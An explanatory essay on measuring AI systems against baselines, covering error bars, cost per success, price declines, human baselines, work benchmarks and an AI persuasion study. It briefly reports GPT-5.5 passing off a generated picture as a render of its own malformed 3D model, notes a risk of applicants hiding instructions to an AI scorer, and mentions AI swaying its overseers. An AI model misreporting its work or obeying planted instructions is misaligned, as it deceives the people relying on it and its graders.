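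Near-zero baselines also inflate ratios. Consider a job with ten independent steps like task A, all of which must succeed. The baseline would finish about one job in ten million and the new model about one in 10,000. The ratio is 1,024, though neither is useful for the job. Such ratios are also unstable when there are few tasks. If the baseline succeeds once in 200 tasks and the system succeeds 8 times, the ratio is 8. One more success for the baseline would cut it to 4, and one fewer would leave it undefined. The difference between the two success rates would change by only half a percentage point in either case.

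The standard formula for the margin of error also fails when a model gets everything right or everything wrong. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that the formula then gives a margin of exactly zero, as if the result were certain. The paper recommends other methods for small tests. For a system with no successes in 20 tasks, two of these methods put the upper end of the 95% range for its true success rate at about 16%, so a baseline that scores zero may have a true success rate above zero.

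### The margin of error of a gain

Both s and b are estimates. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions on a test as a random sample of all the questions the evaluator could have asked. The standard error is the typical distance between a measured score and the score on that whole population. For a success rate s on n tasks it is

√(s(1 − s) / n)

On 100 tasks of type A, the standard error is 4.0 points for the baseline's 20% and 4.9 points for the new model's 40%. If the two took different sets of 100 tasks, the squares of their standard errors add, so the standard error of the gain is √(4.0² + 4.9²), or 6.3 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the measured 20-point gain, so the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from about 8 to 32 points.

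Giving both systems the same 100 tasks narrows this range. Suppose the results are as follows.

| | Baseline succeeds | Baseline fails |
|---|---|---|
| New model succeeds | 18 | 22 |
| New model fails | 2 | 58 |

The evaluator now marks each task +1 if only the new model succeeded, −1 if only the baseline did, and 0 otherwise. The average mark is (22 − 2)/100 = 0.20, the same gain as before. The variance of the marks is their average square minus the square of their average:

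(22 + 2)/100 − 0.20² = 0.20

The standard error is √(0.20/100), or 4.5 points, and the interval narrows to between 11 and 29 points. Without pairing, the evaluator would have needed to run each system on 200 tasks to get an interval this narrow.

Pairing helps because the same tasks tend to be hard for both systems, so an unusually hard set of tasks lowers both scores and has little effect on the difference between them. It requires no extra testing if both systems take the same test anyway. But the evaluator needs both systems' results on each task, which a baseline taken from a published average doesn't include.

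Chance also affects the answers themselves, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. Two runs of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models (*evalci*, 2026). Averaging several answers to each question reduces this noise. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang puts the standard error of a difference between two typical models at 6 points without pairing, 4 with pairing, and 1 to 2 with pairing and averaging. Using both lowers the smallest gain that would pass the usual significance test from 11 points to between 2 and 4.

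Questions that share a source carry less information than the same number of independent questions. When Miller allowed for this on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the standard error of a single model's score rose from 0.44 to 1.34. Published margins of error are often too narrow for reasons like this. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Solomon Messing that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. Even with independent questions and pairing, detecting a true gain of 3 points four times out of five takes about 1,000 questions, under assumptions Miller considers reasonable.

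### When nobody knows the right answers

All these calculations require someone to mark the answers, which is often impossible when an AI system replaces part of an office routine. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) list four reasons in *MARIA*. The correct answer may be unknowable, such as how a detained defendant would have behaved on bail, or it may emerge only years later, such as the quality of a supplier. Finding it may take too much expert time, or an organisation may prefer not to collect it.

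MARIA stands for marginal risk assessment without ground truth, and it comes from Data61, part of the Australian research agency CSIRO. It defines the marginal risk of a new system as

ΔR = R(new) − R(baseline)

R covers several kinds of risk, including reliability, security, fairness and cost. The baseline is the existing process, whose risk the framework assumes is tolerable. Nobody can measure either R directly, so MARIA replaces both with three kinds of relative evaluation.

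- Predictability is how stable a system's outputs are when an evaluator repeats a question, rephrases it or changes the order of the material.
- Capability covers benchmark scores, speed, cost and agreement with human reviewers.
- Interaction dominance is how the systems fare against each other in games with automatic scoring, such as a contest to change the opponent's stated belief.

A system counts as better overall only if it is no worse on any chosen dimension and better on at least one. Otherwise, MARIA calls the two systems incomparable, which is more honest than reducing the comparison to a single number.

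Chen and colleagues examined predictability and capability in an organisation where two people score each application from 1 to 5, and a third steps in if their weighted scores differ too much. They replaced one of the two with a language model. The model gave stable scores when it repeated an evaluation, but it scored at a systematically different level from the humans. It agreed with humans less than humans agreed with each other, and its scores may have slightly favoured large vendors. Using the model saved time but created a new risk that applicants could hide instructions to it in their documents. The paper gives no figures for these findings.

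In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) give figures for a similar trial with 200 synthetic tenders. Inconsistency between reviewers was 3.0% for two humans and 2.8% for a human and an AI model, so the marginal risk was −0.2 percentage points. They conclude that the AI-assisted process is no worse and that an organisation can adopt it safely.

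The evidence is weaker than that. Their method requires the difference between the two processes to stay within a margin, after allowing for uncertainty, but they compare the 2.8% itself with a limit of 5%. With a 5-point margin on the difference, an inconsistency of up to 8% would have passed. Consistency is also a poor measure of quality, since a reviewer who gave every tender a 3 would be perfectly consistent.

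### What agreement can and cannot show

The gain over a baseline can't be larger than the share of items on which the two systems give different answers. When they give the same answer to an item, they are both right or both wrong, so the item adds equally to both scores. If a new system gives the same answer as the baseline on 97% of items, its accuracy can be at most 3 points higher or lower. An evaluator can work this out without marking any answers.

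Agreement says much less about how good either system is. For questions with two possible answers, *Second Order PAC-Bayesian Bounds for the Weighted Majority Vote* (2020) gives the relation

share both get wrong = average error rate − half the share on which they disagree

Two systems that disagree on 10% of items have an average error rate of at least 5%. The average is 5% if they are never both wrong and 35% if they are both wrong on another 30% of items, and we can't determine which from their answers alone.

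Language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. They would have matched 33% of the time if each had picked a wrong answer at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

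Shared errors also distort the gain when one model marks another's answers. Kim and colleagues found that a judge model overrates models less accurate than itself, because it marks their shared mistakes as correct, and underrates more accurate ones. If the judge's accuracy lies between the baseline's and the new system's, the measured gain will be too small.

Measuring a system's quality by how often it agrees with the baseline has a similar flaw. Suppose human reviewers make the right yes-or-no decision 80% of the time. A flawless system would agree with them on 80% of cases, while an exact copy of them, errors included, would agree on all of them. Chen and colleagues warn that agreement may be an invalid measure if one system learned from the other's data, but the flawless system would look worse than the copy even without shared training.

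Extra assumptions can make agreement more informative. In *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017) used logical rules, such as that one item can't belong to two mutually exclusive classes. If a set of answers breaks such a rule, at least one answer must be wrong. On four data sets, they estimated accuracy to within a few percent without using any correct answers. But their method also treats agreement as a sign of correctness, which Kim and colleagues' results make doubtful for current language models.

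An evaluator who can check only some answers should start with the items on which the model and the baseline disagree, because only those affect the difference in accuracy. Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues (2026), in *When Disagreement Labels Do Not Identify F1 Rankings*, studied 3,200 pairs of yes-or-no classifiers, testing each pair on 500 items. The classifiers in each pair disagreed on about 55 items on average, so checking those items instead of all 500 would give the exact gain in accuracy.

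The other measures need more than that. In the paired example above, 76 of the 100 tasks had the same outcome for both systems: 18 successes and 58 failures. If those two numbers were swapped, the baseline would score 60% and the new model 80%. The gain would still be 20 points, but the ratio would fall from 2.0 to 1.33 and the share of errors removed would rise from 25% to 50%. The F1 score combines the share of a classifier's "yes" answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds. With F1, even which classifier scores higher can depend on the unchecked items. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues calculate the best and worst cases for those items and keep checking until choosing the wrong classifier could lower F1 by at most 0.01. The order of checking that needed the fewest checks took 75 on average.

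## Comparing systems at equal cost

The measures in the last section compare one attempt by each system, regardless of cost. Suppose a cheap model costs $0.02 per attempt at an easy task and succeeds 25% of the time, while a strong model costs $0.60 and succeeds 90% of the time. The strong model's gain is 65 points. But $0.60 also pays for 30 attempts by the cheap model. If those attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.98%, about 10 points higher than the strong model's success rate.

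The cost limit in the baseline formula doesn't solve this problem, because it excludes alternatives that cost more than the limit but gives no credit to those that cost far less.

### The cost of a success

Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, combine price and success rate in one figure. A model with success rate R on a problem needs 1/R attempts on average, so at C dollars per attempt the expected cost of a correct answer is

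cost-of-pass = C / R

For a model that never succeeds, this is infinite. The table applies the formula to the two models above and adds a hard task.

| | Cheap model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per attempt | $0.02 | $0.60 |
| Success rate, easy task | 25% | 90% |
| Cost per success, easy task | $0.08 | $0.67 |
| Success rate, hard task | 0.5% | 60% |
| Cost per success, hard task | $4.00 | $1.00 |

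The strong model's gain is similar on both tasks (65 and 59.5 points). But on the easy task, a success with the strong model costs eight times as much as one with the cheap model, while on the hard task it costs a quarter as much.

Erol and colleagues then define the frontier cost-of-pass of a problem as the lowest cost-of-pass among all available models and a paid human expert:

F = min(C₁/R₁, C₂/R₂, …, the expert's fee)

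They assume that a qualified expert almost always gets the answer right, so the expert's cost-of-pass is just the fee. A new model's contribution is how far it lowers the frontier:

contribution = F before the model's release − F after it

Suppose an expert charges $5 for either task and the cheap model is already on sale. When the strong model comes out, the cost of a success on the hard task falls from $4.00 to $1.00, so the strong model's contribution is $3.00 on that task and zero on the easy one. This is a replacement-level measure in dollars, where the replacement is whichever option was cheapest before the strong model came out.

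### Checking and retrying

The costs so far don't include checking the answers. If checking each attempt costs $2, the cheap model's cost per success on the easy task rises to (0.02 + 2)/0.25, or $8.08. The strong model's rises to (0.60 + 2)/0.9, or $2.89, so it is now the less expensive of the two. On the hard task, the cost per success rises to $404 for the cheap model and $4.33 for the strong one.

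The two models break even on the easy task when a check costs about 20 cents. At $30 an hour, that pays for 24 seconds of an employee's time. Running a cheap model many times therefore makes sense mainly where checking is automatic.

OpenAI's *A scorecard for the AI age* (2026) recommends that companies calculate cost in this way, by adding up everything they spend on a type of task, including employee time, review, retries and rework, and dividing by the number of tasks that met the required standard. OpenAI benefits from the conclusion that an expensive model can be the cheaper choice, but the arithmetic is sound. The scorecard's own featured comparison leaves out most of these costs. It reports that GPT-5.6 Sol outscored Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a software engineering test at a 36.2% lower cost, counting only the estimated charge for using the models.

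The formula also assumes that attempts are independent. A model with a 25% success rate may have a one-in-four chance on every task, or it may always solve the same quarter of the tasks and never solve the rest, in which case 30 attempts are no better than one. Erol and colleagues therefore estimate R for each problem from eight attempts, then average the costs.

Eight attempts are too few to detect a low success rate. A model that succeeds 0.5% of the time, like the cheap model on the hard task, will fail all eight attempts 96% of the time, and its estimated cost-of-pass will then be infinite instead of $4.00. Other tasks really are out of a model's reach, and Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* points out that more reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) lets models do tasks that they previously could not do with any amount of computing at answer time.

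Retrying also requires that the user can recognize a success, which multiple-choice tests don't measure. Erol and colleagues calculate that a cheap model guessing at random would have a cost-of-pass of $0.0002 on the four-option questions of GPQA Diamond, but its answers would be useless because the user couldn't tell which were right. One of their remedies is to require several successes in a row for a pass. If three are required, the guesser's success rate falls from 25% to 1.6%, while a model that is right 90% of the time still passes 73% of the time.

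### Which models lowered the cost

Erol and colleagues tested ten models released between May 2024 and January 2025. They sorted the models into families of lightweight models (under $1 per million tokens), large general-purpose models, and reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They paired each model with a human expert and gave each problem to whichever was cheaper. The table shows the average cost per correct answer with the best model from each family.

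| Task | Expert alone | Lightweight | Large | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | $0.02 | $0.00005 | $0.0007 | $0.0011 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | $3.50 | $0.16 | $0.14 | $0.11 |
| BBQ (questions that test for social bias) | $0.10 | $0.0074 | $0.0062 | $0.011 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | $58 | $18.58 | $10.43 | $8.07 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | $12 | $1.31 | $0.96 | $0.21 |
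| AIME 2024 (harder competition mathematics) | $20 | $10.67 | $8.67 | $2.03 |

The paper concludes that lightweight models are the most cost-effective for basic arithmetic and school mathematics, large models for knowledge, and reasoning models for complex mathematics. But in its results, lightweight models were cheapest only on addition and large models only on BBQ. Reasoning models had the lowest cost on the other four tests, despite their higher prices.

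Most of the cost on the hardest tests is the expert's fee. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so each problem sent to a $20 expert adds 67 cents to the average cost per problem. The large model's average of $8.67 is almost exactly the cost of sending 13 problems to the expert, and the reasoning model's $2.03 is the cost of sending three, plus three cents. When Erol and colleagues repeated the calculation with Indian pay rates, the same reasoning model's average fell to $0.49. The calculation also assumes that the user knows in advance which problems the model will fail and doesn't pay for it to attempt them.

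Including reasoning models lowered the frontier over all ten models by 81% on AIME and 74% on MATH-500. Including lightweight models lowered it by 94% on addition and 50% on GSM8K, but by only 0.2% on AIME.

Individual models mattered much less, because another model could usually take their place. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest accuracy of the ten models on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, at 94.4%. Yet removing it would have raised the frontier by 0.0% on all six tests, so a buyer who could choose among the other nine would have lost nothing without it.

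Erol and colleagues had the lightweight and large models answer each question three or four times and take a majority vote, but this didn't lower the frontier on any of the tests either. Three votes triple the cost, so they lower the cost per correct answer only if they more than triple the success rate. Telling each model to estimate a token budget and stay within it did lower the frontier, by 67% on GSM8K and 50% on GPQA Diamond.

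On 16 simulated customer service tasks, a human agent would cost $2.06 per task. Using the best single model reduced the average cost to $1.22, and using all the models together reduced it to $0.73. Newer models have made the rankings out of date, but they may still need a human fallback. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates that current frontier models do tasks at their 50% time horizon (the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time) for roughly 3% of the human cost. If a person redoes the half that fail, the total is a little over half the human cost, excluding the cost of checking the model's work.

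### How fast a fixed capability gets cheaper

A comparison at equal cost goes out of date quickly because the price of any given level of performance keeps falling. Estimates of how fast it falls differ enormously. The last column of the table shows what each estimate would mean for a user with a $10 limit who wants a job that costs $50 today.

| Estimate | What it tracks | Period | Annual fall | Time from $50 to $10 |
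|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2025 | cheapest price per token at a fixed score | from April 2023 | 9- to 900-fold | 3 to 9 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues | cost of running a whole benchmark at a fixed score | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5- to 10-fold | 8 to 12 months |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | cheapest way to complete tasks at a fixed level | since 2023 | 13-fold | 7 to 8 months |
| Zhu | list prices per token across the market, adjusted for capability | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7-fold | about 3 years |

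*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch et al., 2025) calculates the cost of running each model on a benchmark by multiplying the tokens it used by the lowest price available at the time. It then estimates how fast the cost of reaching a given score fell, using only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. That cost fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7-fold a year on a set of AIME-style problems. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on fixing real software bugs, the estimate is 4.7-fold a year, but with only 13 data points, the 90% interval runs from a 32-fold fall to a rise in cost.

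Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* describes its earlier estimate as the drop in price per token at equivalent performance. Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons why their own estimate is lower. Newer models, especially reasoning models, use more tokens per question, so the cost of an answer falls more slowly than the price of a token. Their data also start a year later, after what may have been an unusually fast early phase, and include almost ten times as many models per benchmark.

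How fast the cost falls also depends on the required score. On GPQA Diamond, the cost of reaching the highest band of scores fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of reaching the lowest band fell only 1.7-fold. An evaluator can't apply one rate of decline to every task category.

Part of the fall in price comes from cheaper hardware and competition between sellers. Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models, where competition leaves little room for a markup, and removed the effect of hardware improvements. Prices still fell about 3-fold a year, which they attribute to better algorithms. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses this lower rate to measure technical progress, because the raw price declines also reflect hardware, pricing and developers' choice to spend more on training to make models cheaper to run. The total fall is the right figure for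 a replacement-level baseline, because users benefit from a lower price whatever caused it.

While the price of a fixed score fell, the cost of running the best-scoring model rose 3- to 18-fold a year. Some of the apparent progress at the frontier therefore comes from higher spending. On GPQA Diamond, Gundlach and colleagues' figures imply that the odds of a correct answer rose about 3.7-fold a year among models with the best combinations of price and score, but about 2-fold with the cost of the test held constant. The difference was much smaller for AIME and SWE-bench Verified. These are statistical associations, so they don't prove that extra spending caused half of the improvement on GPQA Diamond.

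*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimates a much slower fall because it measures how the price of a token changed for a model of constant ability. Zhu combined 21,024 list prices with an ability scale built from 4,605 benchmark scores, and found that this price fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. Models already on sale became only 7% cheaper a year, so nearly all of the decline came from new models that were more capable than older ones at similar prices. Zhu's price index didn't fall from January to July 2026.

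Zhu's index covers the whole market, as a price index for national statistics has to, while the other estimates track the cheapest model that reaches a given level. This difference explains only part of the gap. When Zhu tracked only the cheapest model above a high ability threshold, the price still fell just 2.3-fold a year, so the choice of period and threshold must matter too. He can't say whether the price of a completed task fell, because his token counts all date from July or August 2026.

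To predict when an alternative will come within a user's cost limit, an evaluator should use the cheapest-model estimates, preferably those that count the cost of a whole task. Evaluators should be cautious about gains measured on a combined ability scale, because two scales can rank models almost identically and still differ widely on how much better one model is than another. In Zhu's results, six of the ten benchmarks used to link the scale showed signs that newer models had trained on the questions. Removing those six barely changed the ranking of models (a correlation of 0.998), but with one standard correction for measurement error, it cut the estimated annual fall from 53% to 30%.

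### AI methods and the methods they replace

The cheap alternatives discussed so far have been other language models and human experts. In science, the alternative is often a statistical method or a simulation. *The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier* (Manso, Fu and Thompson, 2026) collects 2,507 comparisons of methods from 268 papers published between 2000 and early 2025. In 1,122 of them, an AI method replaced a non-AI method. Here, "AI" means any neural network, "statistics" includes other machine-learning methods such as random forests, and "simulation" includes equation solvers and physical models.

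| Result of switching to AI | From statistics (825 cases) | From simulation (297 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| At least as good, at no extra cost | 13.9% | 41.1% |
| Better, but more expensive | 59.6% | 6.7% |
| Worse, but no more expensive | 2.8% | 44.8% |
| No better, and more expensive | 23.6% | 7.4% |

In the papers that gave numbers, AI methods performed 23% better on average than the statistical methods they replaced and needed about ten times as much computation. They needed about 1/600 as much computation as the simulations they replaced. One network in the collection estimated the properties of gravitational-wave sources about 10,000 times faster than the standard method, but its average error was 22% instead of 18%.

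The share of cases in which AI was at least as good as simulation at no extra cost rose from 30.5% in 2016–2019 to 49.5% in 2020–2024. The share in which AI was no better than statistical methods and cost more has stayed at about 22% since 2016. In one such case, a neural network that predicted the heat given off by spent nuclear fuel took about 32 times as long to train as the statistical method, and its average error was 30% larger.

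The results also vary by scientific field. In Earth and space science, 38% of the replacements were at least as good at no extra cost, compared with 22% in the physical modelling sciences, although AI replaced statistics and simulation in nearly the same proportions in both fields.

These comparisons don't hold cost equal, where cost means computation in whatever unit a paper reported. Only 45% of all the comparisons included a number for it. In the 59.6% of cases where AI beat statistics but used more computation, we can't tell how much of the gap the statistical method would have closed with ten times the computation, for example through more careful tuning or by averaging several models. A running time can leave out the computation used to train the network, and none of these figures includes the researchers' own time. Each paper's authors chose its baselines, so some are probably weak,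 as Hyndman found in forecasting.

The best cheap alternative may also be a hybrid of AI and an existing method. In another 79 cases, researchers added AI to part of an existing method instead of replacing it, and 70% of the hybrids were at least as good as the original at no extra cost.

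## Human performance as the baseline

Human experts vary much more than the cost comparisons above assume. Those comparisons treat an expert as someone who charges a known fee and almost always gets the answer right. If three lawyers score 50%, 60% and 85% on a test of contract review, an AI system that scores 75% beats their average of 65% but scores below the best of them. The lawyers' scores would also change if they had a week instead of an hour, a bonus for each right answer, or the search tools they use at work.

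The evaluator also has to choose what to count. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of game-like environments whose rules the player has to discover. A system might finish a level only after far more trial and error than a person needs, so ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the number of actions the model took on each level with a human baseline. It found that frontier models generally work about as efficiently as people once they understand an environment.

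Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, describe a convention among AI researchers of considering a problem solved when the best system, working alone, surpasses a human baseline. They cite Wei and colleagues (2025), who argued that human baselines need to be rigorous and transparent. An evaluator who claims that a system performs at human level should at least report who the human participants were, what they were paid, which tools and how much time they had, and whether the baseline is their average or best score.

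### Three benchmarks of paid work

Three recent benchmarks of office and freelance work give very different impressions of how close AI is to human professionals. Brand and Burnham (2026) compared them for Epoch AI in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*

- For OpenAI's benchmark, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, had professionals with an average of 14 years' experience write 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Other experts compare the AI's work with a professional's, without labels, and the score is the share of comparisons the AI wins or ties.
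- Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, collected 240 projects, most of them sold by freelancers on the platform Upwork. Evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's.
- Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026), in *APEX-Agents*, had bankers, consultants and lawyers write 480 tasks for the data company Mercor. An AI judge checks each answer against a list of criteria, and the answer passes only if it meets all of them.

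| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average human time per task | 7 hours | 29 hours | 2 hours |
| Material supplied | only what the task needs | only what the task needs | many irrelevant files as well |
| Typical output | documents and spreadsheets | video, audio, 3D models, designs | short written answers |
| Web access | yes | yes | no |
| Top score, February 2026 | 74% | 4% | 30% |

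Task length can't explain the order of these scores, since APEX-Agents has the shortest tasks but only the middle score. Brand and Burnham attribute the low scores on the Remote Labor Index partly to task length and partly to models' general weakness at multimedia work. But the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later found that models' success rates on the index don't fall as tasks take humans longer. Models still can't transcribe music, which a skilled professional does quickly, yet they can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours. The type of output therefore seems to matter more than the length of the task.

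Differences in the material given to models probably explain part of the gap between GDPval and APEX-Agents scores. An APEX-Agents task comes with an average of 166 files, including documents about unrelated clients, and the model has to find the relevant ones. GDPval puts the full context in the prompt, and Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse when the prompt contained less of it. The experts who wrote the APEX-Agents tasks could also test them on frontier models and make them harder, which lowers scores by design.

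APEX-Agents and GDPval also have different grading rules. In the first APEX-Agents results, the best model met 39.5% of the criteria on an average task but passed only 24.0% of the tasks, because missing a single criterion means failing the task. GDPval has no such threshold and compares the model's work with a professional's, so flawed work can win if the professional's is worse.

Counting ties as successes also raises GDPval's scores. GPT-5.2 Pro's 74% in February consisted of 60% wins and 14% ties. Two equally good professionals who tied that often would each win 43% of comparisons, so parity is a score of 57%, not 50%. GPT-5.2 Pro was still well above that. However, GDPval's expert graders agreed with one another only 71% of the time, and Patwardhan and colleagues warn that the graders may have recognized some models by their style.

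Graders of the Remote Labor Index agreed 94.4% of the time, but that is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems because only 2.5% of the work passed. Two graders who each passed 2.5% of the work at random would agree 95% of the time. The index's graders also spent an average of 11 minutes on each piece of work, while GDPval's graders took over an hour per comparison.

Replacing human graders with an AI judge can more than double a model's score. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and tuned it to match human verdicts on earlier models. The judge then scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9% and Claude Opus 4.8 at 18.8%, while human evaluators scored them at 6.3% and 8.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture from an image generator as a render of its own malformed 3D model. A judge that can't use 3D software would miss this. The AI judge for APEX-Agents matched human experts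 on 98.5% of criteria, but those criteria are short factual statements about mostly written answers.

### The scores since February

The top score on the Remote Labor Index has risen from 2.5% at the benchmark's launch in October 2025 to 15.8%, achieved by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reported 16.1% for the model, based on the 218 projects that evaluators had graded before the US government restricted access to it. Fable 5 would still have scored 14.6% if it had failed all the remaining projects.

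Some of this rise may come from better testing conditions. The original tests had a one-hour limit and little of the relevant software. The newer ones allow up to 24 hours and add a second AI agent that criticizes the work until it accepts the work or the budget runs out. Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 per project, not far below the median freelancer cost of $200.

On APEX-Agents, Mercor now lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 82.4%, give or take 4.3 points. Mercor (2026) introduced a revised version of the benchmark in September, so this score doesn't show that performance has nearly tripled since February. Scores from before the revision aren't all comparable with each other either. Mercor's *Opus 5 tops the APEX-Agents leaderboard* called Claude Opus 5 the new leader at 43.5%, although Mercor had earlier announced 49.6% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) ran the tasks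 at each model's default reasoning effort and warns that its scores aren't comparable with the public leaderboard, which uses the maximum.

GDPval's 74% is harder to update. The research company Artificial Analysis runs newer models on the public tasks, but an AI judge ranks their answers only against one another. The ranking leaves out the professionals' work, so it can't show how often a model matches a person.

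### Human time as a scale

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, uses people as a measure of how difficult a task is. It gives each task a length t, the time a skilled person needs to complete it, and fits a curve to a model's successes and failures:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the model's 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and β is 1, the model has a 67% chance on a one-hour task, 50% on a two-hour task and 33% on a four-hour task. The formula is the same as CAISI's ability model, with the logarithm of human time in place of the estimated difficulty. A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take humans, and the model may finish them in minutes.

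Unlike a percentage score, this scale has no ceiling as long as evaluators can find longer tasks. But someone has to time people on those tasks, and hiring experts for several days per task is expensive. Experts can estimate the times instead, but their estimates can be well off. For 96 APEX-Agents tasks, experts estimated an average of 1.70 hours, while other experts who did the tasks took an average of 1.37 hours, so the estimates were 24% too high. Vidgen and colleagues report 33%, apparently because they used the 1.82-hour average estimate for all 480 tasks. If every task's time were 24% too long, the model's time horizon would also be 24% too long.

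A model's time horizon also depends on who is timed. A programmer who wrote a piece of software can fix it faster than a newcomer, so timing newcomers gives the same model a longer horizon. The method also assumes that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI. The Center for AI Safety accepts this assumption for fields such as coding but decided against calculating time horizons for the Remote Labor Index, where the assumption fails.

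### Persuasion against champions and canvassers

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) show how much a measured gain can depend on which people the AI is compared with. Persuasion matters for safety because AI that argues better than skilled humans could help run scams and disinformation campaigns, or sway the people who oversee it. The researchers, mostly from the University of Oxford and AISI, ran four preregistered experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations.

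In the first three experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a persuader, and then rated it again. Nobody told participants whether their partner was human. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI model about a non-political topic. The table shows the shift in agreement compared with that group, in points on the 100-point scale.

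| Human persuaders | Number | Hourly pay and preparation | Shift | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | £12, none | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | £24, 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140, a week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30, 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | £30, 8 more hours of preparation | 9.7 | 4.1 |

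AI's lead in persuasion over random online workers is almost twice its lead over elite debaters. All the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the ten issues, and the best persuaders in every group except the random workers could win up to £1,000. Another group, canvassers, earned more than four times the debaters' hourly rate but were no more persuasive, so pay is a poor guide to skill at this task.

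The coaching tool let the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. After coaching, they made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which could be due to chance. The 4.1 in the table is the AI's lead over the coached debaters in the same experiment. Measured the same way, its lead before coaching was 6.0 points.

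A group's average could hide a few people who are better than AI. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the persuasiveness of each person in the first two experiments, and none of the 318 estimates exceeded the AI's average. Each estimate rests on only about 13 conversations, so the study could have missed a few people who were more persuasive than the AI, but such people can't be common among the groups it tested.

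The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to roughly the debaters' length and pace. The difference was then 0.0 points, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to 1.6. Without the limit, the AI sent 294 words in under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. The number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12 under the limit. Across the groups, making more claims was associated with being more persuasive, and inaccurate claims were about as effective as accurate ones.

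The speed-limited AI is the right comparison for testing whether AI argues better than people per word. The unlimited AI is better for predicting what a chatbot would do in a real campaign, because no campaign would slow its chatbot down.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. The paper describes AI as more than three times as effective, but the 95% interval for the canvassers runs from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. Even if the AI's figure were exact, the ratio could be anywhere from about 2 to 14. The 14.7 pence difference between AI and the canvassers is more reliable, with an interval from 11.3 to 18.1 pence.

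Most of the effect on attitudes faded. Five to ten months later, 2,782 participants from the first three experiments rated the policies again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which left AI ahead by 1.5 points. In a new donation decision, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect.

The results support a strong conclusion about text chats between strangers, but a much weaker one about elections. The participants were paid volunteers who agreed to talk to a stranger, and few voters would give a campaign 14 minutes. The chat software also stopped people from pasting in prepared text or typing while they waited for a reply. Experienced canvassers might do much better in person, as might friends or doctors whom the listener already trusts.

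### Experts are rarely the alternative

A campaign without a chatbot would probably send the same message to everyone, recruit volunteers, or use an older AI model rather than hire world-champion debaters. Most people who ask an AI model about a lease can't afford a corporate lawyer and would otherwise search the web or sign without advice. A model that is worse than the lawyer may still help them a lot.

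An expert is a replacement-level baseline only for someone who would actually hire that expert. The Remote Labor Index comes closest to meeting this condition, because clients paid for most of its projects. Mazeika and colleagues also calculate "autoflation", the percentage by which the projects' total cost falls if a buyer uses the cheapest acceptable method for each one. Autoflation follows the same rule as the frontier cost-of-pass, with the freelancer as the fallback. In the original tests, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects, but these made up only 1.2% of the total value, so it mostly succeeded on cheaper jobs.

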